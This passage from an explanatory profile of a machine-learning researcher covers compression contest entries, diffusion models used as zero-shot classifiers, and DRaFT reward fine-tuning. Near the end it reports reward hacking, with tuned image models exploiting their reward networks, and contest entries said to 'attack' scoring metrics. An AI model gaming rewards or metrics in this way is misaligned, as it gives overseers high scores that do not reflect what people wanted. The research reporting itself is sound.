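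Clark's first entry scored 1.09785. The second, for which Clark doubled the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens, averaged 1.08563 over five training runs, with scores from 1.08463 to 1.08664. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) explain the tradeoff of a larger vocabulary in *Parameter Golf*, a study of the contest. Each token covers about 2.4 bytes of text with the baseline's 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 with 8,192, so the model has fewer predictions to make. But each prediction is harder, and the table of numbers that represents the tokens takes up more of the 16 MB.

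To save space, entrants used quantization, storing the weights as low-precision numbers. Clark had been using a method called GPTQ for most of the weights and now applied it to the token table too. GPTQ chooses the rounded values so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Quantization still made the score worse, from 1.0902 to 1.1024 on average. Scoring each token with more of the preceding text then lowered it to 1.0856.

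### Why fewer bits isn't the only way to shrink a model

Entrants compressed the file after quantization. Clark argued that the compressed size follows the entropy of the quantized weights, which measures how unpredictable they are. A compressor can use short codes for common values and long codes for rare ones, so six-bit weights may take up much less than six bits each.

Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *b* bits there are 2ᵇ levels. If they cover the range from −*k*σ to *k*σ, they are 2*k*σ/2ᵇ apart, and any weight outside the range moves to its edge. The entropy in bits per weight is then approximately:

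$$H \approx \log_2\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}\right) - \log_2\!\left(\frac{2k\sigma}{2^b}\right) \approx b - \log_2 k + 1.05$$

With *b* = 6 and *k* = 12.85, this gives 6 − 3.68 + 1.05, or about 3.4 bits per weight. The range is so wide that about 95% of the weights fall within about ten of the 64 levels. Ignoring the space the code takes up, 16 MB can hold about 38 million weights at this size, compared with 21 million at six bits each.

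The formula also implies, surprisingly, that cutting off large weights at a narrower range makes the compressed file bigger, because the levels move closer together and the weights spread over more of them. Doubling *k* saves one bit per weight, just like removing a bit from *b*, but it doesn't cut off any more of the large weights. An entrant can therefore keep six bits and adjust *k* until the file just fits, though raising *k* makes the rounding coarser. Clark's five files all came within 17,000 bytes of the limit.

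### What others did with Clark's entry

Other entrants quickly built on Clark's code. By April 6 one had reached 1.0828, and on April 9 another reached 1.0810. Both added test-time training, in which the model keeps learning from text it has already predicted. This is essentially dynamic evaluation, which Clark had tried to make use less compute in 2022.

AI agents then improved on the 1.0810 entry. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues had agents propose changes, write the code and learn from the results. After 900 trials in which no human chose what to try, the agents reached 1.0722, mostly by combining known techniques. The contest's best verified score by the deadline was 1.058.

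It is hard to tell how much each of Clark's choices contributed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 and found that those using GPTQ did slightly worse on average than those without it. The same was true of entries that ran some layers more than once, a technique that CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI results, lists for Clark's second entry. Both techniques may still have helped, since they were very common among the strong entries and entrants usually changed several things at once.

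OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights nine entries from the main leaderboard, none of them Clark's. OpenAI chose them to show a range of ideas. One is an earlier entry by the user msisovic, which was the first to make repeated layers work well. Clark's second entry was mainly a strong combination of techniques, and it became a useful starting point for others.

### The NanoGPT slowrun

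Clark also set three records in the NanoGPT slowrun. Entrants get only 100 million tokens of text but can train on them repeatedly (Q Labs, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). The score is the model's average prediction error on unseen text, and each time limit has its own record.

On March 18, Clark lowered the 15-minute record from 3.365 to 3.353 by using a running average of the model's weights. On April 9, Clark lowered the one-hour record from 3.227 to 3.222 by training the model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one. Like ELECTRA, this method gets more training out of the same passage. Clark set a third record on April 17, lowering the one-hour record from 3.214 to 3.211 by changing the algorithm that updates the weights.

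These were small steps, and by early May other entrants had brought the records down to 3.332 and 3.195. But some of those entrants used Clark's additions in longer runs. The first two-hour entry extended Clark's work on predicting several tokens, and a record of 3.001 in the category without a tight time limit used both of Clark's one-hour techniques and several others.

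## What did Clark's work on image generators show?

At Google DeepMind, Clark and several colleagues found that image generators can also recognize objects, and that they rely on shape much more than most image classifiers do. Clark then helped develop a fast way to tune these generators toward a chosen goal, though the method made it easy to tune them too far.

Most of this work is on diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model learns to recover real pictures from copies with random noise added, with the help of their captions. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and a text prompt, then removes a little of the noise at each of many steps.

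### Turning a generator into a classifier

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) uses diffusion models to label pictures by checking which caption helps most in removing noise. To classify a photo of a dog, the program adds noise to the photo and has the model restore it with the caption "a photo of a dog", then "a photo of a cat", and so on for every label. It chooses the label that gives the most accurate restoration. Like Clark's earlier study of BERT's attention, this tests what a model has already learned, without further training.

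The method is based on Bayes' rule. If every label is equally likely beforehand, the most probable label is the one that makes the picture itself most probable. A diffusion model can't calculate that probability exactly, but its error in removing noise gives a bound on it. Clark and Jaini therefore chose the label with the lowest weighted error:

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

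Here *x* is the picture, *xₜ* is the same picture with noise at level *t*, and *x̃* is the model's restoration of *xₜ* given label *y*. The program averages the error over many noise levels and noise samples. The weight, *w* = exp(−7*t*), makes errors at low noise count for more.

The choice of weighting matters a lot for Imagen, the Google generator that Clark and Jaini tested. On one collection of photos, Imagen classified 68.9% correctly with their formula and 56.1% with the weighting from its own training. They designed the formula to resemble weights they had learned from labeled pictures in another collection, CIFAR-100, so Imagen's good result on CIFAR-100 depended partly on those labels.

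The error depends heavily on the random noise, so a simple version of the method needs a huge number of restorations to tell the labels apart. Using the same noisy picture for every label cut the computing about a hundredfold. Dropping labels once a statistical test showed they were very unlikely to win cut it by another factor of eight to ten. But the program still scored every label at least 20 times, which means at least 20,000 runs of the network per picture for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Clark and Jaini acknowledged that this isn't a practical classifier and presented it as a way to study what generators learn.

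### The comparison with CLIP

They compared Imagen and Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, with OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture and each caption into lists of numbers and compares them, so it is much faster. Only Imagen's 64-pixel network worked well as a classifier, so Clark and Jaini tested CLIP on larger photos both at full size and after shrinking them to 64 pixels. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

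| Pictures | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP, small pictures | CLIP, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.6 | |
| Handwritten digits | 79.2 | 19.1 | 74.3 | |
| House numbers | 62.7 | 13.4 | 21.5 | |
| Car models | 81.0 | 77.8 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 62.7 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| Food | 68.4 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 93.3 |

Imagen matched or beat CLIP on all eight collections of small pictures. On the five collections of larger photos, CLIP won four when it used them at full resolution. Stable Diffusion did badly on small pictures, probably because it trained only on large ones. Its ImageNet score fell from 61.9% to 34.6% when Clark and Jaini shrank the photos to 64 pixels.

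Imagen's lead in reading digits is consistent with its being better than Stable Diffusion at putting legible text in images. Researchers can therefore use classification to measure abilities that they would otherwise judge by looking at samples. The results are weaker evidence about which kind of training is best, because Imagen is five times the size of CLIP, which processed more than twice as many pictures in training.

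Clark and Jaini also tested whether the models connect properties with the right objects. Each picture showed two simple objects, such as a yellow sphere and a gray cube. The model had to choose between a correct description and an incorrect one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a color in the picture | 96 | 85 | 94 |
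| Match both colors to both shapes | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Match both sizes to both shapes | 99 | 63 | 52 |
| Match both positions to both shapes | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| Give the color of one shape | 73 | 59 | 53 |

CLIP could recognize colors and shapes but did no better than chance at matching colors to shapes. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, the part that processes the caption, and still matched them fairly well, so the text encoder can't be the whole reason for CLIP's failure. Another likely reason is that CLIP processes the picture and the caption separately, while a diffusion model uses attention to relate the words to parts of the picture.

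Imagen did worse when the description covered only one object, and it often chose the color of the larger object. Clark and Jaini suspected that this comes from the method, because a caption that names the color of a large area helps the model restore a very noisy picture, even if the caption gives that color to the wrong shape.

### Shape, texture and human-like errors

People recognize objects mainly by shape, while most image classifiers rely more on texture. Researchers test this with altered pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. In Clark and Jaini's test, Imagen classified the pictures by shape 84.4% of the time and Stable Diffusion 72.5%, compared with 51.6% for CLIP. ViT-22B, a Google classifier with 22 billion parameters, scored 68.7%.

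In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos extended the comparison to 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photos, for which they had answers from 90 people. They also added Parti, a Google generator that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of using diffusion.

Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. Error consistency measures how much a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures. It is 0 if their mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 if they overlap completely.

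| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, a standard classifier | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

The strongest finding is that all three generators had a shape bias within the range for individual people, which was 92% to 99% with an average of 96%. But CLIP's shape bias dropped from 80% to 57% when researchers used 80 differently worded captions for each label, so the result depends on how researchers prompt a model as well as on what it has learned.

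The evidence for human-like errors is weaker. Imagen set a record, but its lead over CLIP was small, and the other two generators did no better than CLIP. People also agreed with each other much more than with Imagen. Models that don't generate images can also make human-like errors. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently? (2024)* reports that models that answer questions about pictures in words make more human-like errors on shape-and-texture pictures than classifiers trained on ImageNet do.

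Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise causes the shape bias, because it hides fine texture before it hides an object's outline. They tested this by adding the same kind of noise to the pictures used to train and test a ResNet-50 classifier. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, although its accuracy on the unusual pictures fell from 56% to 43%. This is good evidence that noise can produce much of the shape bias, but it can't be the only cause, since Parti reached 92% without diffusion training.

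All three generators were much worse than people at recognizing rotated objects. They also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog, another case where classification exposed a weakness in generation. In a less formal test that used only four pictures, the team gave generators the well-known drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Depending on the prompt, the models turned it into a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, as a person would see it.

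### How DRaFT works

Diffusion models learn to imitate their training pictures, but developers often want something more specific, such as attractive images. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced a method called DRaFT, short for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning. It looks for the weights θ that give the highest average reward:

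$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[r\bigl(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c\bigr)\right]$$

Here *c* is a prompt, *x_T* is the starting noise, "sample" is the whole process of making the image, and *r* is the reward function. The reward usually comes from another neural network, such as one that predicts which of two images people would choose.

Reinforcement learning uses only each image's score. But if the reward comes from a neural network, a program can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. DRaFT extends that calculation back through all 50 denoising steps to the model's weights, which gives a gradient for raising the reward.

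Working backward requires the intermediate results of every step, and storing them all would take too much memory. DRaFT stores only the input to each step and recalculates the rest, a technique called gradient checkpointing. It also keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called LoRA. A layer that multiplied its input *x* by a matrix *W* now calculates *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

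Clark and colleagues got better results with their variant DRaFT-*K*, which makes the image in the usual way but calculates the gradient through only the last *K* steps. They measured the results with Human Preference Score v2, a network trained on people's choices between images. Stable Diffusion scored 0.270 before tuning. After tuning, it scored 0.303 when the gradient was calculated through all 50 steps, 0.343 through the last ten and 0.347 through only the last one. Gradients tend to become extremely large when they pass through many steps, and limiting their size solved only part of the problem.

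Training on the last step still changes the whole image, because the same LoRA weights apply at every step. When the team switched these weights on for only the last few steps, the images hardly changed. It took at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

The gradient from the last step alone varies a lot with the noise. To reduce this variation, DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, adds a little new noise to the finished image twice, has the model remove it each time, and sums the gradients from all the results. Because this doesn't require generating more images from scratch, it adds only about 10% to the computation, while the model learns about twice as fast. DRaFT-LV had the best score, 0.354.

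### How much faster is it than reinforcement learning?

In a test using the names of 45 common animals as prompts, DRaFT raised images' beauty scores, as rated by a neural network, over 200 times faster than DDPO, a reinforcement learning method from earlier in 2023. The test covered only one competing algorithm and one kind of reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling (2025)*, a survey, also concludes that methods like DRaFT have a clear advantage in speed and often in final performance.

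Reinforcement learning can use any score, including a person's judgment, while DRaFT needs a reward function with a gradient. For rewards without one, the survey describes training a network to approximate the reward and using that network's gradient. The tuned model may then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

Many useful rewards have gradients. Clark and colleagues used an object detector to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market, and a classifier for sexual content to make the prompt "swimsuit" produce clothes laid flat instead of people wearing them. They also rewarded images of mice that a ResNet-50 would label as cats. The tuned model drew mouse-shaped animals with cat-like fur, another sign that this classifier relies on texture. Clark's CV lists scaling up the approach for Google DeepMind's Imagen models.

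### Pushing the reward too far

A reward function only approximates what people want, so a model can get a high score in ways they wouldn't like, a problem called reward hacking. When Clark and colleagues trained a model for beauty scores, its images improved at first, but eventually it made nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. A model tuned on human preferences drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Another, rewarded for images that are hard to compress, produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

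The team tried to keep the images varied by randomly disabling up to 95% of the beauty network's units during training, but the model still ended up producing one picture. Rewarding differences between images made them more varied but lowered their beauty scores. Shrinking the LoRA weights after training worked better, because it moves the model partway back to its original state. It also preserved quality better than stopping early or penalizing the model for drifting from the original, as measured by a second preference network not used in training.

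Results from that second network, PickScore, also show that much of DRaFT's improvement is specific to the reward used in training. When the team trained on PickScore, the model's Human Preference Score v2 rose from 0.270 to 0.288. Training directly on Human Preference Score v2 had raised it to 0.347, so less than a quarter of that gain carried over. The model trained on PickScore still beat the other untuned image generators in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.279. But all these scores are predictions of what people would like, which is a reason to be careful with the largest gains.

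Clark and colleagues saw these failures as useful because a method that quickly exposes flaws in a reward function can help researchers fix it.

### Drawing with LLMs

Clark used DRaFT again in the Kaggle contest Drawing with LLMs, which asked for programs that turn text descriptions into SVG files, which describe pictures as shapes instead of pixels. Clark tuned a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to make images that look like SVG drawings. Another program converted each image into rough shapes, and diffvg then refined the shapes using gradients, the same basic idea as in DRaFT.

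In the notes to *SVG Diffusion*, the code for the fourth-place entry, Clark writes that it was the only one in the top five that didn't "attack" the evaluation metrics, meaning that the other four exploited weaknesses in how the contest scored drawings. This is one competitor's description of the others, and exploiting a metric can be hard to distinguish from legitimately optimizing for it, since DRaFT also works by raising an automatic score.
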